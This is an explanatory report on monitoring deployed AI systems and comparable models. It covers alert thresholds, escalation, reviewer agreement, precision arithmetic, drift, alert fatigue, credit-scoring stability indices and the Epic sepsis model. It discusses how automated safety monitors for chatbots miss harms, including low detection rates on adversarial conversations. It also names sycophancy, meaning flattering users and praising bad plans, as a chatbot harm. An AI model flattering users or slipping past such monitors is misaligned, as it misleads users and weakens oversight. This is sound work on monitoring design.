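# Key risk indicators and alert thresholds for deployed AI systems: automated and human review of harms that are hard to measure

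## Indicators, thresholds and review: the basic terms and arithmetic

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what the system does, and what people do with it, once it is in service. Developers also test systems before release, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that these tests mostly take place under controlled conditions, and that the same input can produce different outputs. Organisations that run chatbots, credit models or hospital prediction tools therefore continue to monitor them after release. They choose which quantities to track, set the values at which someone must be alerted, and decide who reviews each case and what that person may do.

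This is routine work for server outages or failed payments. It is harder for flattery, emotional dependence or veiled threats, because counting them requires reading the conversation and making a judgement. A large chatbot service carries far more conversations than people can read. An automated monitor (a classifier, language model or rule that scores inputs or outputs without a person) can score all of them, but it makes mistakes that a careful reader would not. How to divide the work between monitors and people is an open problem in credit scoring, hospital sepsis alerts, content moderation at Meta, the statistics of small labelled samples, OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, Anthropic's study of disempowerment among chatbot users, ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, referrals of flagged accounts to the police, and European regulation.

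### What an indicator measures

Much of the vocabulary comes from banks, which use it to manage operational risk, meaning the risk of losses from errors, fraud, failed systems and similar causes. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measure that an organisation tracks because a change in it signals that a harm is becoming more likely or more common. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), a guidance paper from a professional body for risk managers, gives customer complaints as an example. When complaints rise, it is more likely that something in the underlying process has gone wrong. Financial firms normally keep between several hundred and a few thousand such indicators, according to the trade publication Risk.net's glossary entry *Key risk indicators (KRIs)*.

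A key performance indicator, such as the median time a review team takes to close a case, measures progress towards a target. A key control indicator, such as the share of planted test conversations that a monitor catches, measures whether a safeguard works. The same number can serve as different kinds of indicator, depending on how it is used. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of a count of securities trades not yet confirmed with the other party. The count is a performance indicator for the dealers who made the trades, a control indicator for the team that confirms them, and a risk indicator for the team that settles them, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail.

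A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, while a lagging indicator records harm that has already happened. Managers want leading indicators, but the Institute warns that truly leading ones are rare and that extending a trend line into the future does not create one. Many measures are partly both, such as an unresolved complaint, which concerns a past failure but may also precede a lawsuit. For a chatbot, reports from users' families would be a lagging indicator, while a rise in very long night-time sessions might be a leading one, if somebody could show that such sessions tend to precede dependence.

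*Six steps for preventive KRIs*, an article on Risk.net, describes a simple way to check that "if". After an incident, the organisation looks up what the relevant indicator showed beforehand. If it showed nothing unusual, the indicator may be irrelevant or its threshold badly placed. If it gave a warning, the indicator may be sound, and the organisation has to ask why nobody acted.

AI developers have borrowed the term KRI and changed its meaning somewhat. In risk models of advanced AI, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are currently the main form of KRI, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold in an if-then rule. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill must be protected by a specified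 level of security, to keep the chance that it causes $500 million of damage below 1% a year. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, which suits risks like cyberattacks, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when millions of people use the model. Campos and colleagues expect that indicators from live use, such as incidents found in usage logs, could track real harm more directly.

### Thresholds and escalation

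An alert threshold is the value of an indicator or score that triggers a notification or some other action. Risk managers commonly label values green if they are normal, amber if they are unusual and a manager must work out whether to act soon, and red if they require immediate action. An indicator can have an upper threshold, a lower threshold or both. Lower thresholds are easy to forget in safety work because a sudden fall in alerts looks like good news, but it may mean that the monitor has broken.

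The Institute of Operational Risk gives an example in which open complaints normally range between 50 and 100 a month. A count of 100 triggers an alert to local managers, who must act. At 120 the alert also goes to their divisional managers, and at 150 to general management as well. The gaps between thresholds give each level some time to fix the problem before the next one gets involved. A steady rise, such as from 50 to 60, 70 and 80 complaints in successive periods, may also warrant an alert even though it crosses no threshold.

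The Institute advises collecting at least six months of data, preferably a year, and setting the first threshold where the values begin to cause slight discomfort. This is hard for an AI company to do, because if it replaces the underlying model every few months, it may never have a year of stable history. The practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted identified baselines, and the size of deviation that should prompt a review, as a gap in current practice.

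A threshold is useful only if somebody responds when it is crossed. An escalation path is the fixed sequence of people and decisions that an alert passes through. Each alert needs an owner, a named person who answers for it. Each step needs a time limit, so that the alert cannot sit in a queue, and a reviewer with the power to act, who records what they saw, what they decided and why. Suppose a chatbot company tracks how often its assistant praises plainly bad plans. For an amber alert, an analyst might have a day to read a sample of conversations and the authority to order a larger sample. For a red alert, the head of safety might have an hour to respond and the authority to withdraw the latest update.

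The power to act is probably the easiest part to leave vague. Rao and colleagues report discussions in which one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" and another said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The record of reviewers' past decisions also gives the company labelled examples against which it can later check its automated monitor.

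### Harms that have no unit

The Institute of Operational Risk requires indicators to be reasonably precise numbers. It warns that indicators described in text are usually very subjective and open to manipulation. Taken literally, this rule excludes much of what people worry about in chatbots.

A qualitative harm is one whose presence or severity depends on context and judgement, so it cannot be counted directly, as minutes of downtime can. For example, an assistant might tell a user that she is right to stop speaking to her sister. This may be decent support for someone leaving an abusive family, or it may deepen the isolation of someone who is unwell. A reader needs the rest of the conversation, and perhaps more, to tell which it is.

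One way around this is to quantify only the part that can be quantified. Campos and colleagues suggest describing a harmful outcome in words and then setting a limit on its probability. The equivalent in day-to-day monitoring is to write a definition of the harm, have people label conversations with it, and count the labels. How useful the count is depends on whether different readers would have given the same labels.

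Inter-rater agreement is how often independent reviewers give the same case the same label. The raw percentage flatters the reviewers when one label is much more common than the other, since two people who both answer "harmless" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

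Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates $p_e$ by multiplying, for each label, the shares of cases to which the two reviewers assign it, then adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

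Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 conversations and each call 10 of them harmful. They agree on 5 harmful conversations and 85 harmless ones, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each reviewer instead calls 50 conversations harmful and they agree on 45 of each kind, $p_o$ is still 0.90, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

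A kappa of 0.6 or more generally counts as substantial agreement, but the interpretation depends on how common the positive label is, according to *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a paper on classifying cells in tumour images. This caveat is serious for rare harms. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers who follow the same poor definition will agree very well. A low kappa can result from a vague definition, careless reading, or a harm about which thoughtful people differ. More training helps with the first two.

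### A worked example: one million conversations

Most automated monitors produce a score, and a threshold determines when that score triggers an alert. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a very simple version. As a reply is generated, a second model estimates how likely the reply is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time that estimate drops below a fixed value. Raising the value reduces the number of unsafe replies missed but increases false alarms, and lowering it does the opposite.

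Prevalence is the true share of cases in which the harm is present, including cases that no monitor flagged. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it determines how much of reviewers' time goes to false alerts.

For example, a service might have 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes about 1,000 false alerts. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 alerts are real. This share is low because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. At five minutes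 a case, the day's alerts take about 91 hours to review.

The company could choose a stricter threshold, one that demands stronger evidence before the monitor fires:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 100 |
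| Precision | about 8% | about 38% |
| Daily review time | about 91 hours | about 13 hours |

If a reviewer can read attentively for six hours a day, the looser threshold needs about fifteen reviewers on duty and the stricter one two or three. The stricter threshold also misses 30 more cases every day. Catching those cases with the looser threshold takes about 78 extra hours of reading a day, or roughly two and a half hours per case. That time is obviously well spent if the harm is a credible threat of violence, but probably not if it is excessive praise of somebody's poem.

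Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the two thresholds. The looser threshold gives about 1,010 errors a day and the stricter one about 140. A monitor that never raised an alert would make only 100 errors, the harmful conversations it missed, so its accuracy of 99.99% would be higher than that of either threshold. Someone also has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alert, and how many reviewers the organisation will pay for.

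The right threshold also depends on what follows an alert. A thousand mistaken flags a day do little damage if each only puts a helpline number on the screen, but if each suspends an account, a thousand innocent users lose access. The same score can therefore reasonably have a much stricter threshold for a severe response than for a mild one.

Not every alert has to go straight to a person. Schirmer and colleagues mention halting the reply or using a stronger automated checker as alternatives. If a slower, better model reread the 1,090 alerts, kept 90% of the harmful ones and discarded 90% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 81 real cases and about 100 false ones, or some 15 hours of work, and the service would miss 19 cases. That is far better than the stricter threshold for nearly the same amount of work. But it depends on the second model not making the same mistakes as the first,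 and two language models with similar training may well do so.

All these figures were calculated as if the monitor's error rates were known. In practice someone has to estimate them from labelled conversations, which takes a lot of work when the harm is rare. Under the looser threshold, the 10 missed cases are among roughly 999,000 unflagged conversations. A reviewer sampling these at random would have to read about 100,000 on average to find one missed case, which would take over 8,000 hours.

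Schirmer and colleagues show how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the false alarm rate. They run the monitor on labelled examples and select the most sensitive setting whose false alarm rate, plus a small allowance for the limited sample size, stays under the chosen limit. The allowance is about one divided by the number of examples. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% therefore takes at least 999 harmless examples, and 0.01% takes at least 9,999. At those minimum sizes, the monitor must raise no false alarms on the sample. In one of their experiments, on mathematical reasoning, the permitted rates ranged from 5% to 50%. In the example above, even a 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false alerts a day, too many for people to review individually.

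The guarantee limits false alarms but does not make the monitor better at detecting harm. A checker trained for one kind of harmful material caught nearly all the harmful exchanges in a set of that kind. On conversations in which testers had tried to provoke bad behaviour, the detection rate of Llama Guard, a general-purpose checker, never reached 80%. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as the signal it receives. For flattery or dependence, the quality of that signal is in doubt.

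### Drift and alert fatigue

The guarantee also assumes that future conversations resemble the labelled ones. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the harm, or in the relation between them, and it changes what an existing threshold means. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the technical literature, splits the joint probability of inputs $X$ and labels $y$ into two factors, $P(X) \times P(y \mid X)$. Either factor can change, and often both do. The mix of inputs, $P(X)$, changes if a chatbot becomes popular with schoolchildren. If a harmless phrase becomes a code for self-harm, the correct label for the same input changes, which alters $P(y \mid X)$.

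The review notes that a change in inputs alone is sometimes called "virtual" drift, because the boundary between harmful and harmless does not change. Such drift can still affect a review team. At the looser threshold, if the number of harmful conversations doubles from 100 to 200 a day, alerts rise from about 1,090 to 1,180, or 8%. If harm instead stays constant but a new fashion in role-play raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, alerts rise from about 1,090 to 1,290, or 18%. A manager who watched only the number of alerts would worry more about the role-play than about the doubling of harm. The number of alerts that reviewers confirm is a better indicator here, provided that the monitor's sensitivity and the reviewers' standards hold steady.

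Reviewers may also become less attentive when they receive many alerts and few of them matter. This decline is called alert fatigue, and most of the evidence on it comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The first was overload, in which clinicians receive too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, and the second was desensitisation, in which they gradually become less responsive to the same alert. For every additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Repeated reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance. But responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, although desensitisation would predict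 a decline.

These are associations in existing records, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Content reviewers also do a different job, since handling alerts is their main task, while reminders interrupt a clinician's work. The size of the effect may not carry over to content reviewers, though the direction seems likely to. If it does, the earlier table overstates the benefit of the looser threshold. If tired reviewers missed a third of the 90 real cases among the 1,090 flagged under that threshold, they would find 60. Attentive reviewers would find the same number under the stricter threshold in a seventh of the time.

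Fatigue is hard to measure. A common proxy is the override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss, but a high rate doesn't always indicate fatigue. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some dismissed alerts within moments without feeling fatigued, and still found some of those alerts useful. Others read their alerts and felt worn down by the effort of interpreting them. A high override rate can also result from accurate review, since a reviewer who judges every alert correctly will dismiss 92% of them if their precision is 8%.

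### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest recent account of these difficulties is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. Most of its authors worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants. Its staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements into themes, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes.

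The themes led to six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring looks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring looks for broad downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing.

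Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, falls under human factors, where participants asked how to monitor such "dark design patterns". Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature and had the longest list of specific problems. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this category. The counts show what came up among interested practitioners, not how common each problem is across the industry, because the workshops were not a survey and the organisers worked from notes rather than recordings.

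Several of the complaints match the arithmetic above. Participants lacked reliable labelled data to check a monitor against, and they had trouble detecting drift. They mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people start managing to it. The Institute of Operational Risk had raised the same problem with bank indicators in 2010. Participants also reported that human reviewers struggle to keep up when a system gains users quickly, and that human review adds to the cost.

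Rao and colleagues list "How to balance and integrate automated monitoring and human-validated monitoring?" as an open question and do not recommend a division of labour. One participant asked more narrowly how human annotation should interact with a language model that acts as the judge.

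## Credit scoring: detecting drift with the population stability index

Banks have dealt with drift for decades, because a lender is slow to find out whether its model works. A credit scoring model, or scorecard, turns facts about an applicant into a number, and a higher number normally means a better chance of repayment. The bank builds the scorecard from the records of past borrowers, known as the development sample, and uses it to decide on new applicants. The quality of those decisions may take up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. A bank that waited for defaults before checking the scorecard could make bad loans for up to two years.

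The OCC therefore asked banks for two sets of reports. Back-end reports cover how loans performed, such as how many borrowers fell behind. Front-end reports compare current applicants with the development sample, and a bank can produce them soon after it starts using a model. In slides for a workshop on validating scorecards, the OCC (2006) explained that banks "cannot wait for backtesting results", which compare predictions with what borrowers later did.

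The most common front-end measure is the population stability index (PSI). It requires only scores, not outcomes, which makes it attractive for monitoring harms that are expensive to label.

### The index and its customary thresholds

The bank divides the range of scores into $B$ bands. For each band $i$ it takes the expected share of people, $e_i$, from the development sample, and the actual share, $a_i$, from current applicants. The index is

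$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every term is zero or positive and changes in different bands cannot cancel out. Suppose a bank expected 20% of applicants in each of five bands and finds 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
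| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

Here applicants have moved towards higher scores, so they look safer than before. If the actual shares ran the other way, from 30% in the lowest band to 10% in the highest, the index would still be 0.135. It measures how far the distribution has moved, not whether the move is good or bad.

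The usual thresholds are 0.10 and 0.25. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, which also gave the index its name, though Harold Jeffreys used the underlying formula in the 1940s. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 signals a material change that may require the bank to rebuild the model. Lewis did not connect these numbers to a particular size of shift or to the amount of random variation in a sample. Minitab's help page for its statistical software, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, instead treats 0.2 as the mark of a severe difference.

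A high value can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve (Yurdakul, 2018, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*). Investigators usually then make the same comparison for each variable used in the score. The OCC's workshop slides give the example of the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments. About 12% of the development sample spent more than 12% of their income this way, compared with 34% of current borrowers, and this shift helped lower the average score by 8 points. If the odds of repayment double with every 20 points and start at 20 good accounts for each bad one, an 8-point drop raises the share of bad accounts from about 5% to a little over 6%.

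The slides do not calculate an index for this item, but their figures give one of about 0.72, nearly three times the upper threshold. About 0.16 of that comes from borrowers whose debt figures were missing, whose share grew from 0.04% to 3.6%. That increase alone would trigger an amber alert, and an analyst would have to find out whether the reason was something like a broken form. The OCC's 1997 guidance recommended that banks keep a log of events that affect lending, such as changes of strategy, so that anyone investigating a shift can look up what else happened at the time.

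### How much of the index is chance

Two random samples from the same population will differ a little, and since every term in the index is zero or positive, those differences add up. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, restate an earlier result about how large the total tends to be. If nothing has changed, and the two samples contain $n$ and $m$ people, then approximately

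$$\text{PSI} \sim \chi^2_{B-1}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is the chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom. Its average is $B-1$, so the index averages $(B-1)(1/n+1/m)$ when there is no drift to find. With ten bands, the formula gives:

| People in each sample | Average index from chance alone | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
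| 400 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

With 100 people in each sample, the index would exceed 0.10 in about 83% of comparisons and 0.25 in about 19%, even if the population had not changed. The 0.10 threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate only when each sample has about 340 people. If the population is stable, the index tends to fall as sample size increases, not rise as stated on Minitab's page.

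The formula is an approximation, and the figures for 100 people are rough. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 people in the smaller sample and an expected count of at least five in every band. An empty band makes the logarithm undefined. They checked the formula by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples, and the average index was 0.0183, close to the predicted 0.0180. The paper gives the sample size as 500, but the formula yields 0.036 for that size and 0.0180 for samples of 1,000. One of the numbers is presumably a slip, and the close match still supports the formula.

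Potgieter and colleagues treat the shares in the development sample as fixed, partly because the two samples may overlap. This removes one source of random variation and halves the index's average when the samples are the same size. Small portfolios can still produce false alarms. In their simulations with 50 borrowers and no change, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time with ten bands and 2% of the time with five. Under Lewis's rule, reaching 0.25 could mean rebuilding a sound model.

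They also argue that the fixed thresholds react too little in large portfolios. When they simulated a shift whose true index was 0.10, samples of 500 borrowers in ten bands almost never reached the red threshold of 0.25. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a true index of 0.10 is at the bottom of Lewis's amber range and should not produce a red alert. One of their examples from a South African financial company is more persuasive. Among 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, two bands held 150 and 170 people instead of the expected 500 each, yet the index was 0.106, barely in the amber range.

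### Thresholds that depend on sample size

The simplest fix is to replace the 0.10 threshold with a value from the chi-square formula, such as 0.034 for ten bands and 1,000 people in each sample. An alert then means the change is larger than chance would usually produce. In a very large portfolio, however, almost any real change will trigger an alert, including changes that don't matter to the bank.

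Karasan and Hekimoğlu also derive thresholds for a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample with the average of the two and so still works when one has an empty band. In their simulations with 200 people in each sample, it raised false alarms about 4.3% of the time, while the stability index's rate reached 6.1%. It also detected a real shift less often, in 27% of cases compared with 32% for the index. A bank that switched to the divergence would need new thresholds, because without drift it is only about an eighth as large as the index.

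Potgieter and colleagues change the question from whether the population has moved at all to whether it has moved too far. Their population resemblance statistic is

$$\text{PRS} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{(a_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

The bank first chooses a tolerance, $\delta$, the largest change it will accept in the share of any band. It then chooses two error rates and the multiple of $\delta$ that it regards as serious. In the paper's main application, a serious shift is twice the tolerance. A population within the tolerance has at most about a 5% chance of a red result, and one with a shift of twice the tolerance has about a 10% chance of a green result. For 50 borrowers in five bands, amber starts at 0.074 and red at 0.257. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, amber starts at 0.0039 and red at 0.0044.

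This design is better, but the recommended way of choosing $\delta$ undoes part of the improvement. Potgieter and colleagues tie the tolerance to sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows, from about 4 percentage points with 50 borrowers to 0.15 points with 10,000. As a result, one of the large portfolios was rated red, the signal to rebuild, when bands that should have held 500 people held between 440 and 572. With another reasonable choice of settings, the same portfolio was rated amber.

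A bank could instead use their paper to derive the threshold from a loss it has decided it can bear. If each band has a known default probability, the average default rate of the portfolio can change by at most $\delta$ times the sum of those probabilities. Suppose the probabilities in five bands are 10, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5%, totalling 20%. If the bank could accept a change of half a percentage point in its default rate, it would set $\delta$ at 2.5 percentage points. Nobody has equivalent probabilities for flattery or dependence, so the acceptable shift has to come from judgement.

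### Three kinds of drift

For a lender, drift in inputs, $P(X)$, means that the mix of applicants has changed. Drift in the relation, $P(y \mid X)$, means that the same kind of applicant has become more or less likely to default. Either can cause drift in outcomes, $P(y)$, the share of borrowers who default, so a lender cannot tell from a rise in defaults alone whether the scorecard has become inaccurate.

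The OCC's 1997 guidance describes a common case of input drift. A bank mails a loan offer to people within a range of scores, and those with weaker scores accept far more often than the bank expected. Borrowers at each score repay about as well as the model predicted, yet total losses are much higher than planned. A stability index calculated on the people who accepted could reveal the shift toward weaker scores before anyone missed a payment.

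The index misses changes that affect only the relation between scores and the share of accounts that go bad. In another of the OCC's examples, a score of 200 used to correspond to 60 good accounts for each bad one and now corresponds to 30, so the share of bad accounts at that score has risen from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the same mix of people continues to apply, each score band keeps its share of applicants, so the index is zero.

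*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes how higher inflation or interest rates can reduce borrowers' ability to pay while a debt-collection scorecard still looks stable, because none of its variables measure economic conditions. A marketing scorecard has the same limitation when the sales agent's manner affects who buys.

The bank's response should depend on how the relation between scores and odds has changed. If the odds have halved at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly. On a scorecard whose odds double every 20 points, raising the minimum score by 20 points restores the old odds at the cut-off. If the scores also separate good from bad borrowers less well, moving the cut-off is not enough, and the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model. Only repayment records can distinguish these cases, so the bank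 still needs the back-end reports, however good the early indicator is.

A bank can also use repayment records to check its loan officers' judgment. Officers sometimes overrule the score, and the OCC wanted banks to sort these overrides by reason, including "gut feeling", and to measure how the resulting loans performed. After about two years, a bank can see whether its officers' intuition was better than the scorecard. A company that employs people to judge whether a chatbot was too flattering has no comparable record of outcomes. It can compare reviewers with one another or ask users later, but both methods are less conclusive than repayment records.

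### What US supervisors now ask of banks

The main American guidance on monitoring such models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

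The new guidance describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. It treats comparing predictions with real outcomes as a separate task. If results stay outside a bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The passages on monitoring do not prescribe a statistic, threshold or reporting schedule. How often to report depends on the model, its importance and the supply of new data.

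The principle of "effective challenge", under which experts critically examine a model throughout its life, is more useful for an escalation path. The experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. This addresses the complaint Rao and colleagues heard at the NIST workshops that it was unclear who could act on a finding. But the guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

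The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which gave more specific advice, such as quarterly or monthly reports for banks with large loan volumes. Both agencies exclude generative AI (which includes chatbots) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) on the grounds that these are new and changing quickly. According to the bulletin, a request for information on banks' use of them will follow.

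In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework meant mainly for those excluded systems. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

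Metrics, thresholds and escalation may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy and how fast it changes, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The OCC framework creates no new requirements for banks.

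### Applying the index to conversations

A stability index is weakest for rare events. A conversation has no credit score, so to compute such an index for text, a company would first have to sort conversations into categories, perhaps by topic or by the score an automated monitor gives them. The simplest version has two categories, flagged and not flagged.

In the earlier example of a million conversations a day, a doubling of harm raised daily flags from about 1,090 to 1,180 under the looser threshold. Comparing a day before the increase with a day after gives an index of about 0.000007, roughly 14,000 times smaller than Lewis's 0.10. For two samples of this size, the chi-square formula sets a 5% threshold of about 0.000008, so even the adjusted test would narrowly miss the increase. The harmless role-play trend, which raised flags to about 1,290, gives an index of about 0.000034 and would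 trigger an alert.

Comparing whole weeks would lower the threshold to about 0.000001, and the doubling would trigger an alert, but so would the role-play and many other changes in what people talk about. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. The same users come back day after day, so chance variation is probably larger than the formula predicts.

The company would also have to choose a baseline. A bank has a development sample, but a chatbot company without a stable baseline may compare each month with the one before, which hides slow drift. If the shift in the five-band example, with its index of 0.135, happened in ten equal monthly steps, each monthly comparison would give less than 0.002 and cross no customary threshold. Also comparing each month with one older reference period avoids this problem. When the index rises, a reviewer still has to read conversations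 from the categories that grew, because the index is the same whether the new conversations are dangerous or harmless but popular.

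## The Epic sepsis model: alert thresholds and alert fatigue in hospitals

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis, while a bank may wait two years to find out whether a loan was sound. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of dying. Hundreds of American hospitals therefore use software that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold.

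The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health records company Epic Systems released in 2018. Researchers have struggled to establish how much its alerts help, even though sepsis should be an easy case for automated monitoring because it has clinical definitions and its outcome is known quickly.

### How hospitals set the threshold

The original model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic developed the formula on data from three health care organisations and suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8. The hospital operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose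 6.

A committee that makes this choice is also deciding how much of its staff's attention the alerts will take up. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that used a different sepsis model. An earlier alert there had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. To avoid repeating this, the team chose a cutoff for the new model that gave a sensitivity of 76%, below its target of 80%.

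### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked Epic's model against 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The threshold of 6 produced alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other counts follow by subtraction:

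| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its precision 12%, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. It newly flagged around 22 patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. The alert gave staff only a little information, since 12% of flagged patients had sepsis compared with 5% of the rest.

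The figure of eight assumes that staff assess each patient only once. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would make 109 assessments per case if they reassessed a patient every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours. It also gives 15 rather than eight for a single alert per patient, which doesn't fit the counts above.

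The figure of eight overstates the model's usefulness, because clinicians were already treating many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have assessed 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

In the validation, the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

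Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis is not wrong, but calls its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, imprecise. Asked about false alarms, an Epic spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their practice, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. But moving the threshold would not have helped Michigan much, because the model already missed two-thirds of cases while flagging 18% of hospitalisations. A higher threshold would have missed more cases, and a lower one would have flagged more hospitalisations.

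### More alerts from fewer patients

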